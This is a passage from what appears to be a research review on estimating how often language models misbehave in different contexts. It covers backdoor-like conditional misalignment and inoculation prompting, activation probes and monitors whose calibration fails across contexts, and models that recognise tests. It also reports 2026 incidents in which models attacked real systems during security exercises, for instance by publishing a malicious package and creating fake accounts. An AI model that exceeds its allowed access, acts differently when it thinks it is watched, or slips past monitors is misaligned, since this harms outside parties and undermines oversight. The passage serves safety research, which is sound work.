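| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | 0% | Sea-related wording | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | Answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mix | Below 2.1% | Answer as a Python string | 31.2% |
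| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | Answer as a Python string | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | Request framed as class material | 7.1% |

Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better than dilution, although the rate with the cue was still ten times the rate without it. The effect also depends on the model. GPT-4o trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom framing.

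The best-known version of the third fix is inoculation prompting. Developers add a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour to the bad training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. They hope the prompt will account for the bad answers, so that training changes the model less when the prompt is absent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They tested it using the same answer format as the persona examples. Models trained without the prompt called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training prompt. Even when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters, the persona returned at substantial rates.

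The ten inoculated models in this experiment had the same training data and settings and differed only in the random seed. One failed to suppress the persona at all and was left out of the analysis. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the remaining nine never called themselves Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of answers. A profile measured on one training run can therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same data and settings.

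Training on the model's own answers, which is closer to how companies use reinforcement learning, weakened the effect. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, the model gave misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after such training, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning no longer had any effect on GPT-4.1. In a related test, training on the model's own answers did not substantially reduce the effect in Qwen3-32B.

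The contrast between harmful and harmless examples can't be the whole explanation. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports that misalignment still fell from its baseline, which ranged from 9.5% to 23.5%, in three families of models trained only on harmful examples with triggers. Models seem to tie conduct to features of the training context even when no example rewards this. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports similar learning across seven inoculation setups and warns that it can mislead researchers. A fix may seem to work only because it makes the test prompts less like the training prompts.

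All these researchers created the bad conduct deliberately, so the rates are weak evidence of how often commercial models behave badly. But any bad examples that accidentally enter a company's training data will also be diluted with good ones, and the standard test missed the problem when the examples were diluted this way. A clean result on standard questions measures the rate of bad conduct on those questions and is little evidence of the rate on others.

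### A signal that ranks system prompts by risk

Nobody can test every possible system prompt, so it would help to know which ones are likely to bring back suppressed conduct. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, by Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, offers the best evidence so far that we can predict this from activations.

They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on five sets of bad advice covering medicine, finance, extreme sports, law and security. Every training example included the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They then tested each resulting model under 18 system prompts, including an empty one, the inoculation prompt, "You give risky advice" and "You are an advisor". For each prompt, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions, and an AI judge marked the misaligned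 ones. In the smaller model, the average rate of misaligned answers was 1.2% under the empty prompt and 48.1% under the inoculation prompt.

The signal measures how closely a system prompt puts the model into the state it was in during the bad training. At one chosen layer, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token before the answer. They averaged this activation over all the inoculated training examples to get a reference μ. For a system prompt t, the signal is

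a(t) = average over questions q of cos( h(q, t), μ )

Here h(q, t) is the activation for question q under prompt t. The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The roughly 50 questions used to compute the signal differed from the eight used to measure misalignment, so accurate predictions couldn't come just from information specific to the test questions. Averaging over many questions also removes much of what is specific to each one.

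For comparison, a separate text-embedding model measured how similar each system prompt was in meaning to the inoculation prompt. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with a harmless behaviour, writing in capital letters, which they had inoculated with "You always capitalize your responses." The rank correlations with the measured rates were:

| Behaviour and model | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
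|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably failed on capital letters because the test prompt "Do not write in uppercase" is closer in subject to the inoculation prompt than "Write like a royal herald" is, but less likely to produce capitals. Kwon and colleagues computed each correlation within one fine-tuned model and then averaged over the training sets, so these are between-context correlations.

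The reported correlation is inflated because the researchers searched over layers and used the one with the highest correlation. According to a caption, the search used held-out prompts, but the paper lists only one set of 18 prompts for misalignment. With so few prompts, a rank correlation of 0.77 in a single model has a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.91, and averaging over five models tested on the same prompts only partly narrows it.

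The 18 prompts also include the inoculation prompt, which is an easy case, but including it makes little difference. If that prompt ranks first on both the signal and misalignment, removing it lowers the activation correlations from 0.89 to 0.87 and from 0.77 to 0.73. The text correlations fall further, to 0.61 and 0.42.

A more serious restriction is that someone has to know the reference state, which requires the inoculated training examples or at least the inoculation prompt. A developer has these, but an outside auditor usually doesn't. The method also can't search for conduct that came from an unknown part of the training data. The experiments cover only two behaviours in one family of models, and they don't show that the similarity causes the behaviour to return.

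Finally, a high rank correlation shows that the signal ranks prompts well, but it doesn't give each prompt's rate of unsafe answers. If that rate is 48%, five sampled answers will include at least one unsafe answer about 96% of the time, so a developer with 18 prompts should test them directly. The signal becomes useful when there are many thousands of prompts, such as the system prompts written by a company's customers. It can be computed without generating or judging answers, and could select the few hundred prompts most worth testing.

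### Predicting what an edit to the prompt will change

A text-embedding model is a weak baseline for judging activation-reading tools, because it can't reason about what effect a prompt will have. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared these tools with a much stronger baseline, a capable language model that reads the conversation.

The CHIVE system starts from real user conversations and samples 30 responses to each prompt. One AI model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, and an AI agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause, sampling new responses after each edit. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. In another case, a model helped an employee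 secretly get round a safety review, and the agent traced this to a line in the system prompt asking for directness, honesty and boldness.

The measured effects of the edits are used to test predictions. A second AI agent, the predictor, reads a conversation and a proposed edit, then gives the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moved by at most 15. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations: natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

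None of the tools improved the predictions, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. This held for three families of predictor, and it still held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool. The tools did influence the answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they missed the cause or misled the predictor. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the conversation already showed both. A judge found that the natural language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

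In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the test may understate the tools' usefulness. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake, and more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. Investigators in real audits also concentrate on unusually specific or surprising outputs, while the test averages over ordinary ones. They often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was hiding something, rather than what it would have done otherwise. The paper adds that nobody knows how well any predictor could do, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

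The researchers don't find these reasons very comforting. Failure on simple behaviours is a bad sign for harder ones, and a claim about a model's beliefs is often reassuring only because it implies something about what the model would do in other circumstances. When the goal is to predict context rates, the distinction between beliefs and conduct doesn't excuse the failure, because a context rate describes how the model behaves when the prompt changes.

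A better reason for caution is that CHIVE can study only large shifts. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the standard error of the change can reach 13 percentage points. CHIVE would therefore count an edit that turned the uneven model's chat context into its coding context as no change, even though the edit would make failure a thousand times as likely.

Two reasons probably explain why activations helped Kwon and colleagues but not CHIVE's predictors. The first is that narrow fine-tuning leaves conspicuous traces in a model's activations, and Kwon and colleagues knew exactly which trace to look for in their inoculation study. The second is that behaviours that arise in ordinary use depend on some feature of the prompt that a predictor can already see by reading it. The inoculation study didn't test whether a capable language model could have ranked the 18 prompts by reading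 them. Several are open requests for bad advice, so such a model might have done well.

Data on measured edits did help. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. When Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on data about each other, they predicted each other's behaviour as well as each predicted its own. The gain therefore seems to come from evidence about conduct, not from special access to the model's own internals. Collecting this evidence costs about $1 to $2 per investigation. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used the same system to collect about 5,000 measured edits for Qwen3.6-27B.

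### When the same score means different things

A signal that ranks cases well within every context can still fail when used to compare scores between contexts. Suppose a calibrated probe predicts a 2% chance of failure for each of 10,000 runs, and 200 of them fail. If 90 of the 9,000 chat runs and 110 of the 1,000 coding runs fail, the true rates are 1% and 11%. The prediction is therefore too high for chat and too low for coding, although it matches the overall rate. If coding grew to half of these runs, the overall rate would rise to 6% while the probe still predicted 2%.

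*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) shows such a shift in a controlled test. An assistant based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct receives requests to read, delete or otherwise handle files, and the user has permission for only some of them. A probe on the model's activations scores each request, and a controller can block the highest-scoring tenth and refer the next tenth to a reviewer. The 384 pairs of permitted and forbidden requests are split equally into four groups. The first uses familiar operations and prompt formats. The second uses deletion, which was missing from the probe's training data, the third uses an unfamiliar XML format, and the fourth uses both.

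The probe separated forbidden from permitted requests perfectly within each group (AUROC 1.000). But its scores ran higher in some groups than in others, so with a single cutoff, 63.2% of the interventions went to deletions in a familiar format and 18.4% to deletions in XML. Given the group sizes, the controller caught all 96 forbidden deletions in the familiar format but only 28 of the 96 in XML, although the operation and the violation were the same. A score based on the model's own output probabilities caught about 70% of the XML group. Erramilli suggests that calibrating separately for each operation and format might fix the problem, but the experiment couldn't test this because the calibration data contained neither deletions nor XML.

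The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) also ranked requests less accurately when harmful and legitimate ones shared a topic. Schwarz trained probes on five models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. On a broad test, the AUROC was at least 0.996 for every model, and the probes blocked at most 1.2% of legitimate requests. Schwarz then tested them on 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. The AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At the same thresholds, the probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

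A new threshold helped only partly: when Schwarz chose it using other matched pairs, the miss rate and false-block rate still averaged 23% to 33%. Other kinds of classifier trained on the same broad data made the opposite error, blocking at most 21% of legitimate requests but catching only 20% to 67% of harmful ones. Training on matched pairs fixed most of the problem in the three models where Schwarz tried it, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The activations therefore contained the information needed to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, but the original probes had learned something broader, like the earlier probes that mostly detected a prompt's domain. Text-only classifiers also did well after matched training, and adding activations did not measurably improve them.

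Three of the five models met all the criteria Schwarz had set in advance for a serious failure of this kind, and two gave mixed results. Both Schwarz and Erramilli tested whether a probe detects a bad request, not whether the model then misbehaves. A probe for the model's own conduct could shift in the same way, because the activations it reads also encode the prompt's topic and format.

Correcting a shift requires failures from the new context, which greatly reduces how much testing a signal can save. If a context's scores are all too high or too low by a constant factor, testers need about eight failures to estimate that factor to within a factor of two with 95% confidence. At a failure rate of 1%, that takes about 800 runs, which also estimate the context's failure rate directly with the same precision. A signal that needs recalibration in every context may still rank inputs within each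 one, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to find the contexts' failure rates. To reduce that testing, a signal's calibration in some contexts must hold in untested ones.

### How finely to divide contexts

An average over a broad context can hide differences within it. The 0.41% rate after harmless retraining in *Conditional misalignment* came mainly from two of the eight questions. If those two produced all of it, they averaged about 1.6%. As the share of insecure code in the training mix grew, the overall rate rose steadily, but on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Extra training runs confirmed that these peaks weren't noise.

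Finer contexts leave less data in each. Suppose testers have 19,000 runs without a failure and divide them equally. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on each context rate is:

| Number of contexts | Runs in each | Upper bound on each rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | 0.016% |
| 20 | 950 | 0.32% |
| 200 | 95 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 16% |

Each bound holds with 95% confidence on its own. For all 20 to hold at once with 95% confidence, the rule becomes roughly 6/n, which doubles the bounds to about 0.63%. Splitting the data is worthwhile if the rates in the two parts probably differ by more than the precision testers lose.

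How contexts are divided matters as much as how many there are. Earlier psychologists had divided situations by place and activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. Mischel and Shoda divided them by what happened to the child, such as teasing or praise, because the same event occurs in many places and a pattern tied to it carries over. They warned that if a division matters only to the researcher, the resulting profiles will be unstable and meaningless. "Coding product" is comparable to a place. A person watching, tests that keep failing and permission to delete files are closer to events, and they occur across products. Dividing contexts by subject would have missed the Python-string cue, because the questions were about money, boredom and marriage.

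A practical way to find the features that matter is to edit a prompt and measure whether the failure rate changes. If removing one line from a system prompt changes the rate, prompts with and without that line belong in different contexts, whereas a file name can be ignored if renaming the file has no effect. Activations might also help, since system prompts that put a model into similar states tended to produce similar rates in the inoculation study. But nobody has shown that grouping prompts by activations gives better contexts than grouping them by text.

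Testers should define each context before they count the failures in it. If they draw a context around a cluster of failures they have already observed, they will overestimate its failure rate, for the same reason that a search overestimates p(x) on the input it finds. With enough data, they can use half of the runs to define the contexts and the other half to estimate the failure rates.

Testers don't have to choose between treating each context separately and merging them all. They can combine a context's own results with a prediction:

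estimated C(k) = (f + m · g) / (n + m)

Here f is the number of failures in n runs of the context, g is the predicted rate, and m is the weight given to the prediction, counted in runs. g can be the rate that the signal predicts for context k, or the average rate across contexts if there is no signal. The value of m depends on how far such predictions were from the observed rates in contexts where someone checked. If the typical error is σ, then m is about g · (1 − g) / σ².

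For example, a predicted rate of 1% with a typical error of 1 percentage point carries as much weight as about 100 runs. If 100 real runs then produce 3 failures, the combined estimate is (3 + 1) / 200, or 2%. If the typical error were only 0.3 points, the prediction would carry as much weight as about 1,100 runs, and the estimate would stay close to 1%. Using the formula this way requires measuring σ on contexts that were not used to fit the signal.

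### Evidence that a predicted profile can be trusted

When testers can reproduce a context, testing the model in it directly gives the best evidence. About 300 runs without a failure put the rate below 1%, provided the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in that context. A signal can't replace these runs if its calibration in that context is unknown.

Before a developer can rely on the signal in untested contexts, it has to predict rates in whole contexts that were left out when it was fitted. Leaving out individual runs is not enough, because the signal would still be fitted on other runs from the same contexts. If a developer used the signal to set a ceiling on the rate in each of 59 randomly chosen new contexts, then measured the rates and found every one below its ceiling, this would show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such contexts have rates above their ceilings.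 With 18 contexts, the number of system prompts in the inoculation study, the figure would be about 15%. Each context also needs enough runs to measure its rate, so checking ceilings of 1% in 59 contexts would take at least 18,000 runs.

The comparison should include a capable language model that is given the same prompts and test results. If it predicts the rates equally well, the activations add nothing to the prediction. Developers also have to repeat the check after retraining, given how much the inoculated GPT-4.1 models differed between seeds.

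Kwon and colleagues come closest to this standard. They use the right kind of correlation and measure the signal and the conduct on separate questions. Their result justifies using activation similarity to decide which system prompts to test first in an inoculated model, but it doesn't justify assigning a failure rate to an untested prompt.

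## When tested contexts differ from deployed ones

Testers who have measured a model's rate of unsafe conduct in each context can predict its average rate under a new mix of traffic without running the model again. The prediction assumes that the tests covered every context in use and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment.

### Reweighting by deployment shares

Let v(k) be the share of context k in deployment. If each context rate is the same as in testing, the deployed average is

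A(deployed) = Σ v(k) · C(k)

Suppose agentic coding grows from 1% to 20% of the uneven model's traffic, at the expense of chat:

| Context | Context rate | Share in tests | Failures per million | Share in deployment | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.001% | 98.99% | about 10 | 79.99% | about 8 |
| Agentic coding | 1% | 1% | 100 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Rare trigger | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 0.01% | 50 |
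| All traffic | | 100% | about 160 | 100% | about 2,060 |

The average rises about 13-fold, from 0.016% to about 0.2%. The worst possible input doesn't change, but the worst input in a small sample does, because the chance that ten random inputs include a coding task rises from about 10% to 89%.

Reweighting also magnifies sampling error, since each coding run in the test now counts 20 times as much. If testers drew 19,000 runs from the old traffic, only about 190 would be coding runs, and there is a 15% chance that none of those would fail. For an estimated deployed average of 0.2%, the standard error would be about 0.14 percentage points. Testers who knew the new traffic shares in advance would assign nearly nine-tenths of the 19,000 runs to coding, which would cut the standard error to about 0.016 points.

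The formula also requires the mix of inputs inside each context to stay the same. Suppose, as before, that all coding failures happen in unattended sessions, which make up a fifth of the coding sessions in the test. If four-fifths of coding sessions in deployment are unattended, the failure rate in coding rises from 1% to 4%, and the average rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. Testers could have predicted this by treating attended and unattended coding as separate contexts.

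### A context nobody tested

If a deployed context u was never tested, its rate C(u) is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1, so the context adds between 0 and v(u) to the average. For example, if an untested context replaced 1% of the uneven model's original traffic, the average could be anywhere from about 0.016% to about 1%. A small traffic share therefore limits the error in the average, but not the rate within the new context or the worst case.

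In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic had run many cybersecurity exercises, but none that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope, a gap that "cybersecurity exercise" was too broad a context to reveal.

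Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about one in 70 million transcripts. It then built simulated exercises with similar features, where Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The two figures show how a very low average can coexist with a very high rate in one context. They don't measure quite the same thing, because most of the scanned transcripts showed no sign of internet access and the AI auditor running the simulations tried to bring out bad conduct.

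The 82% can't be converted into an average rate in deployment either, because Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise there. They would add about 0.08 percentage points to the average if they arose in one task in 1,000, and a thousandth of that if they arose in one in a million.

### When a model recognises the test

A prediction can also fail for contexts that testers did include. Since p(x) depends only on the input, a model can behave differently in a test only if the test input differs from real ones, for instance through an implausible company name or a familiar benchmark format. Evaluation awareness in effect splits a context in two. Let e be the share of test runs in which the model represents the situation as a test, q₁ its misbehaviour rate in those runs, and q₀ its rate in the others. The measured context rate is

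C(test) = e · q₁ + (1 − e) · q₀

Suppose the uneven model recognises 90% of its coding tests and never misbehaves in those. Its measured rate of 1% then means q₀ is 10%. If it never mistakes real work for a test, its deployed coding rate is also 10%, and with coding at 20% of traffic the average is 2% instead of 0.2%. More generally, q₀ is at most C(test)/(1 − e), but calculating this limit requires measuring e. If the model recognises every test, the measured rate puts no limit on q₀.

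Tests can also overstate the danger. A model that treats a scenario as a game may take actions that it would avoid if it represented the consequences as real.

| Target | Effect of an untested context | Effect of test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | The error is at most the context's share of traffic | The contribution of every tested context may be too low or too high |
| Worst case | The untested context may contain a far worse input | A bad input found in testing is still bad if someone can send it in deployment, but clean tests provide little evidence about inputs that look real |
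| Context rate | The rate in the new context is unknown, and the other rates still hold | The measured rates themselves may be wrong |

Either problem also breaks the same-distribution assumption behind the worst-case forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

### Measuring recognition that a model doesn't mention

Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may internally represent that it is being tested without writing anything about it. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are meant to find such cases. They use one copy of the model to describe its activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from that description.

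In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 summarises snippets of text. The describing copy learns to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the rebuilding copy learns to produce the activation from the summary. Without this stage, the descriptions are nonsense. In the second stage, the two copies train together, the describing one by reinforcement learning. The rebuilt activations explain 0.3–0.4 of the variance in the originals after the first stage and 0.6–0.8 after the second.

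This process does not reward a description for being true. The two copies could develop a private code, but the researchers found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse.

To measure evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and generated a description for each token. They counted a transcript as aware if an AI grader found that any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the AI grader agreed with them 97% of the time.

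They applied this measure to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Written awareness exceeded 5% only on a scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In one run, the model declined without mentioning a test, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

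For comparison, 2 of 50 real transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code, counted as aware. Both were about designing evaluations, so the subject of a conversation can trigger the measure. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with 50 transcripts, the true rate in such internal use could be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% in an evaluation may not differ from the rate in ordinary use.

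The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail scenario, it detected less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in writing, because a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. Even the descriptions of tokens next to a written remark about testing didn't mention it.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected when they changed the situation:

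- **Real traffic.** Measured awareness was low in deployment transcripts and higher on many of the evaluations.
- **Realism edits.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were within noise.
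- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. Adding this direction to the activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered it.

The realism edits are probably the most informative check. The steering check is partly circular, because it adds information about testing to the activations and then reads it back. Together, the checks support using the measure to compare evaluations. But the measure can't be used as e in the formula above, because its value depends on how many tokens the researchers choose to read. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, reading 10 tokens would mark about 10% of transcripts as aware, and reading 50 would mark about 39%.

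A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether it was being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, treat a model's ability to distinguish tests from deployment separately from its propensity to do so. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. That result is less reassuring if the models tend to make the distinction unprompted, because a distinction they make only when asked can't have affected what they did earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that follow-up questions also let the model draw new inferences from the whole transcript.

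### Belief and conduct in the 2026 incidents

The most serious of Anthropic's four incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Throughout the run, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs did. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The same model interpreted the same evidence very differently once it had a long history of work on the exercise. Testing how realistic a scenario is by showing a model isolated excerpts may therefore reveal little about how the model will represent the scenario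 in the middle of a task.

Anthropic also edited the transcripts at chosen points and let the models continue from there:

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Evidence that the internet is real | The reasoning raises this possibility in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but the model still acts outside its sandbox in about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | The model never uploads the package by its original route |
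| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation is real | The model backs off in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a years-old business | The model acts against the real company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the edit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access is not permitted | This falls to 23% |

Evidence that changed what Mythos 5 wrote about whether its situation was real did not noticeably change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 called the company real in 89% of its answers to follow-up questions. Its conduct depended on permission, which it claimed to have in 75% of answers. Dividing contexts by whether the model represents its target as real would therefore separate safe from unsafe conduct in the research model but not in Opus 4.7.

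The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded a similar incident in its own tests. It had deliberately left internet access open and disabled some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. As of August 2026, AISI did not yet know how far the agent had treated the situation as fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

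The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the institute later replayed the incident, starting from a summary of the model's actions so far. The institute edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often agreed that attacking would cause harm, so its answers to direct questions were a poor guide to its conduct in the same situation.

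This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an explicit statement stopped the original upload. The statement's position may explain the difference. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder that only named targets were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. A fact in a summary may also lose influence as the model continues working. If so, where information appears is part of the context, and short tests can miss failures that appear only in long sessions.

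The rate also depended heavily on the model. In Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

Internal signals added little certainty about whether Mythos 5 represented its environment as real or simulated. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and natural language autoencoders described the environment as real for 44 of them (19%). Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the descriptions can include made-up details. A comparable figure from runs in environments that were actually simulated would show how much of the 19% to discount.

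### Whether recognition causes good conduct

Suppose testers find that a model misbehaves in 1.5% of runs where it internally represents that it is being tested, and in 5.5% of other runs. These figures can arise even when recognizing a test has no effect on the model's behavior, so they don't establish that recognition makes it behave better or that its deployed rate will be about 5.5%.

Suppose half the scenarios are blatant temptations and half are subtle ones. The model misbehaves in 1% of the blatant scenarios and 6% of the subtle ones, whether or not it recognises a test. It recognises 90% of the blatant scenarios as tests and 10% of the subtle ones. The runs it recognises as tests are mostly blatant scenarios, with a misbehaviour rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. The other runs are mostly subtle scenarios, with a rate of 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 6% = 5.5%. The overall rate is 3.5%, and removing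 all recognition would not change it.

A model's conduct can also influence its stated beliefs. Anthropic paused the PyPI transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to uploading the package, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might do so. By action 250, as it kept working on the plan, this had fallen to about 15%. Anthropic suspects that the model came to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. In the simulated exercises, every run with severe harm included a statement that something about the situation was fake, but this doesn't show that the harm would have stopped if the model had represented everything as real.

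Steering experiments help because they change the model's representation while keeping the scenario's text the same. If subtracting the direction that represents being tested raises the misbehaviour rate, the rise can't be due to a difference between blatant and subtle scenarios. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this kind of steering to check their measure of awareness. To study conduct this way, testers have to count failures in the steered runs, and they need many runs when failures are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, they need about 2,300 runs with steering and 2,300 without it. About 100 of each are enough for the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 10%.

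Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did measure conduct in a small experiment on rewards. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. This produced more odd answers than adding a random direction did, which is causal evidence that a representation the model hadn't put into words affected its answer. However, this was a toy task, and the model's behaviour was sensitive to changes in the prompt.

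Steering has its own confounders. A direction computed from prompts about testing may also carry information about caution or obedience, and a strong push can put the model into a state that never occurs in use. Random directions of the same size help control for general disruption. When Anthropic replayed the research model's runs with a neutral sentence added to its reasoning, the model backed off in 14% of runs, up from 5.5%, so part of an intervention's effect may come from intervening at all. Even a clean steering result shows how recognizing a test affects behavior only in the scenarios tested. The incidents suggest that this effect differs between models and may even reverse between kinds of test.

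### Predicting the rule a model follows on unseen data

Interpretability researchers once hoped that their tools would serve as a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that looks safe in training will remain safe in deployment. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet but cautioned against reading too much into their existence. A model can have a feature for lying because it represents the concept, without being inclined to lie.

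In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) test a simple version of this hope. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well, because every training string satisfied both or neither. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings that, like the training strings, satisfied both rules or neither.

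The researchers then used 1,000 unfamiliar strings, such as "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Most models followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. A few one-layer models followed a cruder rule that counts any string starting with an opening parenthesis as valid. They didn't use this rule on familiar strings, where it would have misclassified half the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, a mechanism with no visible effect in tests can determine what a model does in a new context.

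The signal came from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much weight it gives to each earlier token. At the final token, some heads distinguish positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from other positions. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. This held separately for two-layer and three-layer models. Attention patterns also improved the predictions when the researchers already knew each model's training settings.

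A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. The models could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and the training sentences fit both rules. An attention pattern on familiar sentences again predicted which rule a model followed on unfamiliar ones.

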